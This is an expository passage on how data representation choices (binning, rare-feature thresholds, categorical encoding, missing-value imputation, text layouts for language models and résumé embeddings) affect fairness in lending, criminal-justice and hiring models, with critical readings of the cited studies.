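Binning also merges people, and the bin boundaries determine who ends up together. A common method gives each bin the same number of people. If one group has lower incomes, its members will be concentrated in the lowest income bins, so a person's bin will partly reveal their group.

Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, propose moving the boundaries to prevent this. They call a binning unbiased if every bin has the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. For every group $G$ and bin $B_j$ in a dataset of $n$ people,

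$$\frac{|G \cap B_j|}{|B_j|} = \frac{|G|}{n}.$$

Bins can satisfy this only if every boundary falls at a point where $r_i = r_n$, where $r_i$ is the group's share of the $i$ people with the lowest incomes and $r_n$ is its share of the whole dataset. The first bin has the right mix only if it ends at such a point. If the next bin also has the right mix, so do the two bins together, so the second boundary must meet the same condition, as must every later one. Any set of such points will also work, because between two of them, $i$ and $j$, there are $r_n j - r_n i$ members of the group among $j - i$ people, which is a share of $r_n$.

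Asudeh and colleagues illustrate this with eight red and eight blue people, ordered from lowest to highest income as RRBRBBRBRRBBBRRB. Counting from the lowest income, blue people make up half of the total after 6, 8, 12 and 14 people, so an unbiased division into four bins must place its three boundaries at three of those four points. This makes some bins much larger than others. The relaxed version, called $\varepsilon$-biased binning, allows each group's share of a bin to differ from its overall share by up to $\varepsilon$. The table shows the result for $\varepsilon = 0.17$.

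| Method | People in each bin | Blue share of each bin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25%, 75%, 50%, 50% |
| Unbiased | 6, 2, 4, 4 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Relaxed | 5, 3, 4, 4 | 40%, 67%, 50%, 50% |

Balancing the bins can also make the people within them less alike. In the lowest of the equal-sized bins, the red people have an average rank of 2.3 in the income order and the one blue person has a rank of 3. In the lowest unbiased bin, the red average is still 2.3, but the blue average is 4.7. If repayment depends only on income, a lender who sees only the bins will treat the two groups alike, which helps the red applicants. But a lender who also knows each applicant's group can now predict repayment better by rating red applicants lower. This is the incentive in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem about group membership.

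Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge that balancing each feature separately does not balance combinations of features. Suppose everyone answers two yes-or-no questions. Members of group A always give the same answer to both, while members of group B always answer yes to one and no to the other. If half of each group says yes to each question, neither answer alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it with certainty.

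### Results for German loans

Asudeh and colleagues tested whether less biased bins lead to fairer models, using the German loan data, which cover 1,000 people. They divided age, loan amount and loan duration into six bins each, and trained models to predict which loans were high-risk. They then moved the boundaries to reduce the bins' bias by sex to about 80%, 60% and 50% of its original level, and retrained the models each time. The table gives the results for logistic regression. F1 combines the share of risky loans the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A negative equal opportunity gap means the model approved creditworthy women less often than creditworthy men.

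| Remaining bias in the bins | Accuracy | F1 | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (equal-sized bins) | 0.67 | 0.25 | −0.079 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.23 | −0.020 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.022 |
| About 50% | 0.70 | 0.18 | +0.012 |

Changing only the bins almost eliminated the gap, which fits the definition of representation-induced bias. Asudeh and colleagues conclude that their method can greatly reduce unfairness with little loss of performance.

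However, 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would also have an accuracy of 0.70, and no gap. The model in the last row comes close to approving everyone, which makes parity easy to achieve. If F1 refers to the risky loans and the test data have the same 70:30 split, its scores imply that it flagged about 7% of applicants and caught only one in nine of the bad risks. The original model flagged about 14%.

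The model with 60% of the original bias is better evidence, because its gap shrank to about two points while F1 held steady, but it was no more accurate than approving everyone. Asudeh and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, and in such a small dataset a gap of eight points may be due to a few women in the test data.

The sex labels are also doubtful. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) notes that the original dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), this variable contains a coding error, but many fairness studies still used it to infer people's sex years after corrected documentation appeared. A method that uses these incorrect labels to balance bins by sex may therefore leave them unbalanced.

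There may also be no unbiased binning. When Asudeh and colleagues divided loan amounts into three bins and tried to balance them by sex, they found no exact solution in about a third of their samples. With more bins, that share rose to nearly 60%. When they allowed a deviation of three percentage points, they found a solution in every sample, usually with bins of almost equal size. In simulated data with more than two groups, exact balance was almost never possible.

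### Chicago mortgages

Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, tried the relaxed method on a larger problem, with 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area and seven racial groups. With five equal-sized income bins, a group's share of a bin differed from its overall share by up to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers found no solution with a tolerance of three, four or five points. They found one at eight points, but it left most of the imbalance in place and made the bins very uneven. Bin sizes differed from an equal share by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% with the original bins.

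A solution may have existed at the lower tolerances even though the search failed to find one. Asudeh and colleagues' search method looks for a cut near the middle of the sorted list that leaves an acceptable mix on both sides, then repeats this within each part. They present a proof that it finds a solution whenever there is one, but it can miss a solution if the first cut is poor. For example, if 16 people are in the order RRRRBBBBRBRBRRBB, boundaries after the 8th, 10th and 12th people give four perfectly balanced bins. The search accepts the cut after the 8th person, then tries to divide the first eight people into two balanced bins, which is impossible.

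The method also gives little protection to very small groups, because it measures imbalance in percentage points of the whole bin. The smallest group in the Chicago data, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, has 171 applicants. If all of them were in one of five equal bins, they would make up 0.8% of that bin, compared with 0.2% of the dataset. A tolerance of one percentage point would allow this. Asudeh and colleagues mention comparing the shares as a ratio instead, which would be more sensitive to small groups.

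Rathod and colleagues then looked for combinations of characteristics that often went with a refusal, and found the same three before and after changing the bins. This is weak evidence about whether the new bins were fairer, because all three combinations included a high debt-to-income ratio, and the researchers had changed only the bins for income and loan amount.

None of the patterns found included race, although lenders refused 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of White applicants. The search ignored any pattern that covered less than 10% of all applications. Refused Black applicants made up only about 6%, so no pattern linking Black applicants to refusals could have met the threshold, however strong. Rathod and colleagues recognise this and warn that the missing patterns are not evidence that bias is absent.

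### Characteristics too rare to keep

A minimum frequency can remove information from individual records in the same way. In Elstner and Potthast's simulation, a 2% rule kept fewer of the features reported by small subgroups. The simulation tested their wider proposal that developers start by asking people which of their own characteristics matter to the decision. A caseworker or teacher could answer on someone's behalf. The answers form a list $d_i$ for each person $i$, which may include characteristics that no analyst would have thought to record.

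The developer then pools the lists and calculates each feature's prevalence, the share of people who reported it. The common record $x$ keeps every feature whose prevalence is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$. Elstner and Potthast define a person's coverage as the overlap between their own list and the common record,

$$\frac{|x \cap d_i|}{|x \cup d_i|},$$

but their reported results appear to use a simpler measure, the share of the person's own features that the record keeps. For example, they give a coverage of 0.69 for someone who kept 20 of 29 features. By the formula, a person with 29 features and a common record of 236 could not score above 0.12. The simpler measure is also the more sensible one here, since it doesn't penalise a record for including features that matter to other people.

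A model can learn very little about the effect of a rare feature, which is a good statistical reason to leave it out. In a population of 400, a feature at the 2% threshold belongs to eight people. If half of them repay their loans, the standard error of the estimated repayment rate is about 18 percentage points.

But the same threshold is much harder for a small group to meet. If only one subgroup reports a feature, eight people are 3% of the largest subgroup in the simulation (237 members) and 36% of the smallest (22 members). Collecting more data would make the estimates more reliable but would not change these percentages. A 2% rule would still discard a feature that 76 of 4,000 people had reported. A minimum number of people would address the statistical problem more directly than a minimum percentage.

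Elstner and Potthast recommend trying several thresholds and comparing coverage with accuracy. They used synthetic data only, and got these results:

| Minimum prevalence | Features kept | Average coverage | Coverage of worst-covered subgroup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 539 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 0.688 |
| 2% | 236 | 91.8% | 70.8% | 0.717 |
| 10% | 95 | 70.0% | 54.0% | 0.670 |
| 45% | 10 | 20.2% | 19.9% | 0.518 |

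They chose the 2% threshold because it gave the highest accuracy while keeping average coverage above 60%. Accuracy was 0.029 higher than when keeping all features, but this gain is smaller than the ±0.046 spread they report for the 2% result. The simulation therefore does not clearly show that removing rare features improves accuracy, though it does show that removing too many reduces it, since accuracy and coverage both fell at thresholds above 10%.

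Coverage was also a poor guide to the model's accuracy for each subgroup. At the 2% threshold, the smallest subgroup had the lowest coverage, but the model's accuracy for it was 0.727, the same as for the whole population. The subgroup with the highest coverage (93.9%) had the lowest accuracy (0.633). The smallest subgroup had only 22 people, so its accuracy is very uncertain. A more basic reason for the mismatch is that coverage gives every feature equal weight. In the rent example, a record could include 28 of a person's 29 features and still leave out the years of rent payments that would have got them the loan.

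Elstner and Potthast propose publishing the coverage of each group before a system goes into use, and then telling each new person how well the record fits them. In their simulation, 100 new people arrived after training. For 50 of them, the record kept at least 90% of the features each person reported. For two, both from the smallest subgroup, it kept less than 75%. The proposal would flag people like these two for possible human review. Of the new people, 79 reported at least one feature that nobody in the training population had mentioned. The researchers built such features into the simulation, so this number is not a forecast. In a real system, repeated reports of the same new feature could show that the record needs updating.

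This depends on people giving useful answers. Elstner and Potthast note that people may forget relevant facts or misjudge what matters, and that some are better than others at describing their circumstances. If members of a disadvantaged group report fewer of their relevant features, their coverage could look high because the calculation leaves out the features they didn't report. Applicants for a loan or a job also have a reason to mention only what helps them. A fuller list may also contain sensitive information, such as an illness, that the organisation would not otherwise have.

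Reporting coverage could still expose losses that usually go unnoticed, such as when software blends a rare category into the average or an audit uses racial categories too broad to show who is affected.

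## Turning categories and missing values into numbers

Most learning methods work only on numbers, so someone has to choose how to encode answers such as "rents" and what to do with blanks. The chosen numbers can mislead a model even when the record keeps every category, however rare. Some newer systems instead give the record to a language model as text, but the layout of the text also affects the model's decisions.

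### Three encodings of the same answers

Suppose a third of a bank's past borrowers rented, a third owned their homes and a third lived rent-free. The repayment rate was 80% among owners and 60% in each of the other two categories.

The two ways of coding housing described earlier are called ordinal encoding, which numbers the categories 1, 2 and 3, and one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Target encoding replaces each category with the average past outcome of its members. The table shows what a linear model and a decision tree can do with each. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the housing code is above 1.5.

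| Encoding | Renter | Owner | Rent-free | Repayment a linear model predicts | Questions a tree needs to isolate owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% for everyone | 2 |
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 60%, 80%, 60% | 1 |
| Target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60%, 80%, 60% | 1 |

Ordinal codes force a linear model to score owners midway between the other two categories. People in those two categories repay at the same rate, so the model's best fit predicts a 67% repayment rate for everyone. A tree can isolate the owners by splitting the codes at 1.5 and then at 2.5, if it has enough data and its designer allows enough splits.

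One-hot encoding works well here but becomes awkward with many categories. Fifty occupations need 50 columns, nearly all of them zeros, and a decision tree has to split on one occupation at a time. Target encoding needs only one column, and a single split on it separates occupations with high repayment rates from those with low rates.

However, target encoding can merge categories. Renters and people living rent-free both become 0.6. This matters if, for example, renting is a good sign in young applicants and a bad one in older applicants, while living rent-free is the reverse. Target encoding can also turn an ordinary feature into a summary of past discrimination. In the earlier example of a lender that knows only an applicant's district, target encoding would replace the two districts with 0.44 and 0.56, the loan officers' past approval rates.

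A more informative encoding can widen the gap between groups. With a cutoff of 70%, the linear model with ordinal codes rejects everyone, while the same model with one-hot columns approves only the homeowners. If half of group A and a sixth of group B own their homes, switching to one-hot columns raises the demographic parity gap from zero to 33 percentage points.

### When a category has very few members

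An average over very few people is unreliable. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with five people from the records of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The one African-American person has the label 1, the three Caucasian people have the labels 1, 0 and 0, and the one Hispanic person has the label 0. Target encoding therefore gives the three groups the values 1, 1/3 and 0.

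For the two groups with one member, the encoding is that person's label. A model trained on these rows can predict those two people's labels correctly by copying the encoding, and will then treat every later African-American defendant as high-risk because of one person.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which pulls each category's average towards the average for the whole dataset. If $n_i$ people belong to category $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of them with a label of 1, the smoothed value is

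$$s_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i + m}\,\hat p_i + \frac{m}{n_i + m}\,\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall share and the analyst chooses $m$. The overall share here is 0.4. With $m = 5$, the African-American value becomes 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5. The other two are 0.375 and 0.333.

| Group | People | Target encoding | Smoothed, $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Caucasian | 3 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
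| Hispanic | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |

Smoothing protects small groups from sampling noise, but it also pulls their encodings toward the overall average, even when they truly differ from it. Suppose the true share is 0.60 in a group with five members and 0.40 overall. With $m = 20$, the group's encoding will average 0.44. The encoding for a group of 500 with the same true share would average 0.59.

A second remedy adds random noise to the encoded values during training but not when the model makes predictions. The noise makes the feature less useful, so the model gives it less weight. For instance, if the encoded values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a linear regression on that feature alone will learn about a tenth of the original weight. Both remedies are forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

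### Bias that more data can and cannot remove

Mougan and colleagues divide the bias from encoding a protected attribute into two parts, which they derive for a model that knows only the protected attribute. Let $p_i$ be the true share of positive outcomes in group $i$. The most accurate rule predicts a positive outcome for everyone in the group if $p_i$ is above one half, and for no one otherwise. Among people whose true outcome is positive, the rule therefore finds either all of them or none:

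$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, Z = i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i > 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the group. The equal opportunity gap between a group and the reference group is 0 if their true shares lie on the same side of one half, and 1 if they don't, however small the difference between them. This is irreducible bias, because the model already knows the true shares and more data would not change them. Giving both groups the same prediction would close the gap but cause more errors.

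Reducible bias arises because the developer has to estimate $p_i$ from $n_i$ people. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i) = \frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{n_i},$$

which is large for small groups. If the true share is 40%, an estimate from three people will land above one half 35% of the time, and the model will then make the wrong prediction for the whole group. With 100 people, this happens less than 2% of the time. The error can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which side the reference group is on. Developers may not notice it, because very small groups barely affect a model's overall accuracy.

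### Encoding ethnicity in the COMPAS data

Mougan and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a gradient-boosted model, which combines many decision trees, on the full COMPAS records. They compared three ways of handling ethnicity: one-hot encoding it, target encoding it and leaving it out.

The models in this experiment learned to predict the risk band that COMPAS assigned, with medium and high combined, not whether the person reoffended. A model that predicted these bands perfectly would have no equal opportunity gap, even if COMPAS were badly biased, because the measure treats the bands as the truth. A positive prediction is also bad for the defendant here, unlike in lending.

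Encoding ethnicity raised the AUC of all three models by at least 0.04, a useful gain given that all the AUCs lay between roughly 0.64 and 0.74. It also made every model less fair, in some cases by a factor of ten. The fairness totals weight each ethnic group equally regardless of size, so a few people in a tiny group can change the totals a lot.

The researchers also combined ethnicity and marital status into one feature with 46 values, a common way to improve accuracy. The table shows a linear model's largest equal opportunity gap between any group and the reference group.

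| Encoding | Ethnicity or marital status alone | The two combined |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute left out | 0.015 to 0.08 | 0.16 |
| One-hot | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Target, no regularization | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Target with noise | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Target with smoothing | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Combining the attributes can increase both kinds of bias, since the smaller groups have noisier averages and their true shares may differ more. But a gap of 0.16 remained even when the model received neither attribute, so encoding accounts for only part of the 0.26 gap.

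Regularization brought the combined gap back to the level reached by leaving the attributes out. Mougan and colleagues' reason for keeping them is that a moderate amount of noise, with a standard deviation of around 0.3, removed most of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy. With much more noise, the results often matched those of a model without the attribute in both fairness and accuracy. This suggests that regularization helps mainly by making the model rely less on ethnicity.

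The small loss of accuracy was an average, however. As the noise increased, the AUC fell only slightly for African-American defendants, who make up 44% of the data, but dropped sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each make up less than 1%. The figures for such small groups are imprecise, but a developer who tuned the noise using overall accuracy would not see the loss.

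Smoothing had almost no effect on the gradient-boosted model. Trees use only the order of the values, which smoothing often leaves unchanged, as in the five-person example. The remedy therefore has to suit the learning method. Mougan and colleagues found similar results when predicting income from Californian census data, but two datasets are too few to show that target encoding is generally fairer than one-hot. Without regularization, the two encodings give nearly the same results in the table.

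### Mixing encodings in one record

Textbooks usually recommend numbering categories that have a natural order, such as education levels, and using one-hot columns for those that don't, such as race. *Encoding Matters* (Kopp, Maudet and colleagues, ESANN 2025) argues that following this advice can bias a model towards some features over others.

They measured how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling its values and recording how far the predictions moved:

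$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{\kappa K} \sum_{\pi} \sum_{x} \left| \hat P(y = 1 \mid x) - \hat P(y = 1 \mid \pi(x)) \right|.$$

Here $x$ runs over all $K$ combinations of categories and $\pi$ over $\kappa$ different shuffles. They then changed the encoding of only some features and measured the reliance again. The cleanest test used artificial data in which two features had exactly the same relationship with the outcome, so any difference in reliance had to come from the encoding.

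Kopp and colleagues found that the choice of encoding changed how heavily a small neural network relied on a feature in all their datasets, five real and three artificial. The network generally relied most on one-hot features. If a lender follows textbook advice and uses one-hot columns for race and a single number for education, the model may therefore rely on race more than the data justify. Kopp and colleagues recommend encoding all categorical features the same way.

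The study measured reliance, not differences in outcomes between groups, so the harm to any group is an inference. It also used training sets of only 100 examples to make the effect easier to see, and the effect was weaker in the real data than in the artificial data. Encoding every feature the same way can also reduce accuracy. One-hot columns usually gave the best accuracy, but target encoding did better on a heart disease dataset whose categories were ranges of continuous measurements, because one-hot columns discard the order of the ranges.

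### One game in four forms

*Representation-Induced Algorithmic Bias* (Stanton, Dermoudy and Ollington, 2022) tested 14 reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The study involved no people; each algorithm repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray.

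The researchers wrote the game in four theoretically equivalent forms that differ only in how they express the rewards. For each algorithm and form, they tried 100 combinations of the learning rate and the weight given to future rewards, and recorded how often the players cooperated or betrayed each other. The algorithms behaved significantly differently across the four forms. According to the project's code page, *Equivalence Study 2021* (2021), the researchers later corrected an error in one algorithm, reran the experiments, and reached the same conclusions.

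Adding 10 to every reward can change how a learner explores, even though it changes nothing for a perfect player. Suppose a learner starts by valuing every move at zero and usually repeats the best move it has found. If all the rewards are positive, the first move it tries looks better than the rest, so the learner tends to repeat that move. If they are all negative, every untried move looks better, so the learner keeps exploring.

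This is good evidence that changing the form alone can alter what a system learns, but not evidence of unfairness, because no group is better or worse off in any of the four forms.

### Filling in missing values

Missing values must also be replaced with numbers, often the one for the most frequent answer. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, and 40 in each group have savings. Of those with savings, 90% would repay, compared with 50% of those without. The bank has complete records for group A but is missing the savings answer for half of group B, including 20 people who have savings.

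"No savings" is the most common recorded answer, so the bank fills every blank with it. The model now predicts a 90% chance of repayment for people with recorded savings and 56% for everyone else. With a cutoff of 70%, the bank approves 40 people in group A and 20 in group B. It approves 55% of the people who would repay in group A and 27% in group B, although the two groups are identical in reality.

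The bank could instead delete incomplete records before training. The model would then learn the correct rates, but the bank would still have no way to score the 50 applicants with blanks. An audit of only the complete records would show no gap between the groups, because the model approves 40% of the applicants with complete records in each group.

A third option is to treat "missing" as its own category. Like the group label in the family history example, this corrects the average prediction, which becomes 66% for the 50 applicants with blanks. But the bank would still refuse the 20 of them who have savings. Only applicants from group B have blanks, so "missing" is also a proxy feature.

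Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data. Values are "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the data. They are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as the applicant's group. They are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when people with little education are less willing to report it.

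Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, tested how much these patterns matter. They took three standard fairness datasets, on credit, criminal justice and income, and deleted a large share of the values in one or two features strongly related to the outcome. For the second pattern, they made the gaps more common in the disadvantaged group. They then compared four methods:

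- deleting incomplete records
- filling gaps with the most common value
- predicting the missing value from the other features
- copying it from the most similar records

The pattern of missing data had no significant effect on fairness. Deleting incomplete records gave the fairest results on average, but the best method often depended on the learning algorithm.

The savings example, which falls under the second pattern, seems to contradict this because it was built to show the harm at its clearest, with no other features from which to guess a person's savings. In real data, other features often make up for part of what is missing. Bhatti and colleagues describe an earlier study of six datasets in which filling in the gaps was more accurate than deletion but less fair. Some of deletion's apparent fairness may therefore come from weaker models that distinguish less between people in general.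 They also cite research that did find a link between fairness and the pattern of missing data. The evidence supports checking several methods on the data at hand, but not a general rule in favour of deletion.

### Records written out as text

A language model receives a record as text, so a developer must choose the wording, the order of the fields and the layout. A loan application might become a list of labels and values, a sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a four-year loan, or JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. For a conventional model, column names have no effect and column order has little or none.

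In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) measured the difference with artificial data, which no language model could have seen. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a few worked examples with ten numerical features and asked it to predict the outcome for new cases. Renaming the features from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the average error by 82% in one setting, and reversing the order of the examples changed it by 69%. Reordering the rows or columns changed the error of a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, by at most 0.15%.

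The researchers measured attention, which is how much each piece of the input contributes to the output, in a second language model, Llama 3. The first and last examples, and the first and last features within each example, received the most attention, which could explain why order matters. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order reduced the 69% change to 44% when there were ten examples, but increased a 2% change to 6% when there were 500.

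Newer models are still sensitive to layout. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on 3,481 records from ten datasets. Four were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The original requests gave each record as a bare list of values. Rewriting it as sentences, JSON or another layout changed 12 to 21% of decisions, and reordering the columns changed 15 to 23%. For every model, about a third or more of the decisions changed under at least one rewrite. Repeating an identical request changed only 2 to 9% of decisions for the models with publicly available weights.

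Overall accuracy often barely changed, because the decisions that changed were mostly borderline ones, which the models got right about as often as wrong. The researchers did not break down the results by group. If the changes are spread evenly across groups, the harm is that some people arbitrarily lose a loan because of the order of the columns. If one group has sparser records and therefore more borderline cases, its members will face more of these arbitrary decisions.

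Two other studies did compare groups. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available language models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several layouts. Layout affected both accuracy and the gap between men and women, and two layouts that read more like natural language tended to give higher accuracy but larger gaps. Without worked examples to learn from, many models approved or refused nearly everyone, which brings the gap close to zero without making the model fair. With records in JSON, none of the models, which are now old, beat a simple logistic regression.

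The second study, *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested four commercial services that accept uploaded files. The researchers saved each of 1,000 medical, financial and other records as plain text, JSON, CSV (a simple spreadsheet format) and Markdown (lightly formatted text). On average, 41% of records received different decisions depending on the format. In one case, a service using GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal priority when their information was in plain text. When the same information was in CSV, it gave one of them higher priority on the basis of their jobs. On one dataset, three of the four services treated groups defined by age and job differently when the records were in CSV, but identically in the other formats.

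That is the most direct evidence that a record's format can create a disparity, though the study's fairness score shows only which format had the widest gap, not how wide it was. Randomness also accounts for some of the 41%. With CSV files, one service gave the same answer three times in a row for only 14% of the records in one dataset.

No layout has yet been shown to be fairer everywhere. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026), rewriting a date as a number was one of several changes that did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covers hiring, credit and urgent care, reports that the design of a test can affect a language model's decisions about as much as demographic bias does. An auditor who tries only one layout could therefore mistake an effect of the layout for discrimination,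 or miss discrimination that appears with another layout.

Zhang and Cheng's team suggests converting every file to the format that works best for the service. Using one format removes most disagreement between formats almost by definition, but the conversion also improved accuracy. On one dataset, converting CSV files to Markdown raised the OpenAI service's accuracy from 70% to 99%. Higher accuracy does not show that the chosen format treats groups equally.

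Zhang, Ye and Zha found that a model's confidence can identify many of the decisions that would change if the table were rewritten. Among the quarter of records each decision model was most confident about, at most about 3% of decisions changed under any rewrite. An organisation could therefore try several layouts for the uncertain cases and send those with conflicting answers to a person. It may not need a language model, since methods designed for tables matched or beat the language models once they had about 64 labelled records to learn from. Most lenders have far more than that.

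## Learned numerical representations of text

An embedding is harder to inspect than a one-hot column, whose meaning is easy to work out. It contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody chose what any one of them means. Organisations use embeddings to compare résumés, essays and reference letters, which don't fit into the columns of a table. The training that makes embeddings useful also builds social associations into them.

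### How an embedding absorbs associations

Training typically starts with arbitrary numbers for every word. The model repeatedly predicts a word from the words around it, and after each prediction the learning procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more likely. Words that appear in similar surroundings require similar predictions, so they end up with similar numbers. The numbers for "nurse" move closer to those for both "hospital" and "she" because texts often mention "nurse" with each of them, and the procedure does not separate facts about a job from facts about who has usually held it.

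A toy version shows the effect. Suppose we describe each word with just two numbers, how often it appears near "he" and how often near "she". "Engineer" gets (8, 2), "John" gets (9, 1) and "Mary" gets (1, 9). The usual measure of how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. "John" and "engineer" have a similarity of 0.99, while "Mary" and "engineer" have a similarity of 0.35. Real embeddings have many more numbers, most of which have little to do with gender, so a name has a much smaller effect. Simple systems represent a document by the average of its words' embeddings. Newer ones take a single embedding from a language model that has processed the whole text. Either way, a different name at the top of a résumé gives a slightly different embedding.

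Researchers first documented these associations in single words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, whose title is the kind of analogy that word embeddings produced. They measured a word's bias by its position along a line between male and female words, and proposed a way to remove the bias. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues adapted a psychological test of people's implicit associations to measure how close one set of words lay to another. They found biases like those of humans. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, notes that this test suits short word lists and doesn't extend naturally to whole résumés.

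### Ranking résumés by similarity

A recruiter can convert a job description and every résumé into embeddings, rank the résumés by their similarity to the description, and read only the top ones. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested how this ranking changes with the applicant's name. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Each résumé was headed by a first name associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women, always followed by the surname Williams.

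All three embedding models were built on Mistral-7B, a language model trained to predict the next token. Their developers had trained them further to give matching texts similar embeddings and mismatched texts dissimilar ones. For each model and occupation, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and tested whether the groups appeared equally often. This gave 27 tests for each comparison between groups.

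| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

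Black men fared worst, losing to White men in every test. The overall preference for men's names hides this because it does not hold between Black men and Black women. The percentages are shares of tests with a statistically significant difference, so they don't show how many interviews anyone would lose. Not all the percentages in the first row correspond to a whole number of tests out of 27, so they may be averages over several cutoffs.

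The race result depends heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When they used equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may be responding largely to how common a name is. This would still disadvantage Black applicants if their names are rarer in the training text, but the study doesn't show a general preference for White names. The study also used only 40 first names for each race, and the same names appeared on all the résumés, so a few unusual names could have affected many tests.

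Small effects matter in this kind of ranking because the similarity scores are close together. On average, résumés from the right occupation were only 0.0437 more similar to a job description than résumés from other occupations. The differences are likely to be even smaller among applicants who work in the right field.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how changing an applicant's first name affects their individual ranking. They ranked résumés against real job advertisements using four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, then replaced each first name with one associated with another race or sex. On average, about 46% of the résumés in the top five fell out of the top five after the change. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% fell out under every model.

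Some of this is instability rather than bias. Seshadri and colleagues also replaced names with others from the same group, added ten typing errors, and turned line breaks into spaces. The models were sometimes about as sensitive to these changes as to a change of race or sex. They also favoured different groups. Cohere's model selected White women most often in 48% of cases, while Mistral's did so in 5% and selected White men most often in 73%. An employer could therefore change which applicants benefit by switching suppliers.

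In many languages, removing the name from a profile would leave gender in the grammar. French and German job titles, for example, often reveal it. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) created 669 pairs of freelancer profiles in five languages. The profiles in each pair differed only in pronouns, job titles and other gendered wording. The researchers found disparities in languages with grammatical gender, but models of similar size differed markedly in how much the wording affected them. The most accurate models were not necessarily the least fair, so an employer may be able to find one that is both accurate and fair.

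A smaller test by employees of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup had milder results. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked 100 artificial candidates for five jobs and added details suggesting characteristics such as sex, age or disability. Applicants' scores and their chances of staying on the shortlist remained within the researchers' tolerances. Two other measures, changes in rank and the quality of the ranking, had borderline results, one of them even for the neutral résumés. These differing results support using several measures, but a test on 100 artificial candidates can't show that such systems are generally fair.

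Measuring bias directly in the embeddings is less reliable than checking who gets selected. Yadav, of the recruitment company Randstad, compared the embeddings of men's and women's biographies within the same profession. Further training a model to imitate another model's output lowered the average similarity between the men's and women's embeddings from 0.78 to 0.60, which looked like a large increase in bias. But the difference was unstable, and in some cases reversed, after Yadav shifted all the embeddings to have an average of zero or removed their main directions of variation. Much of the original change may therefore have been in the overall layout of the embeddings rather than in how they represent gender.

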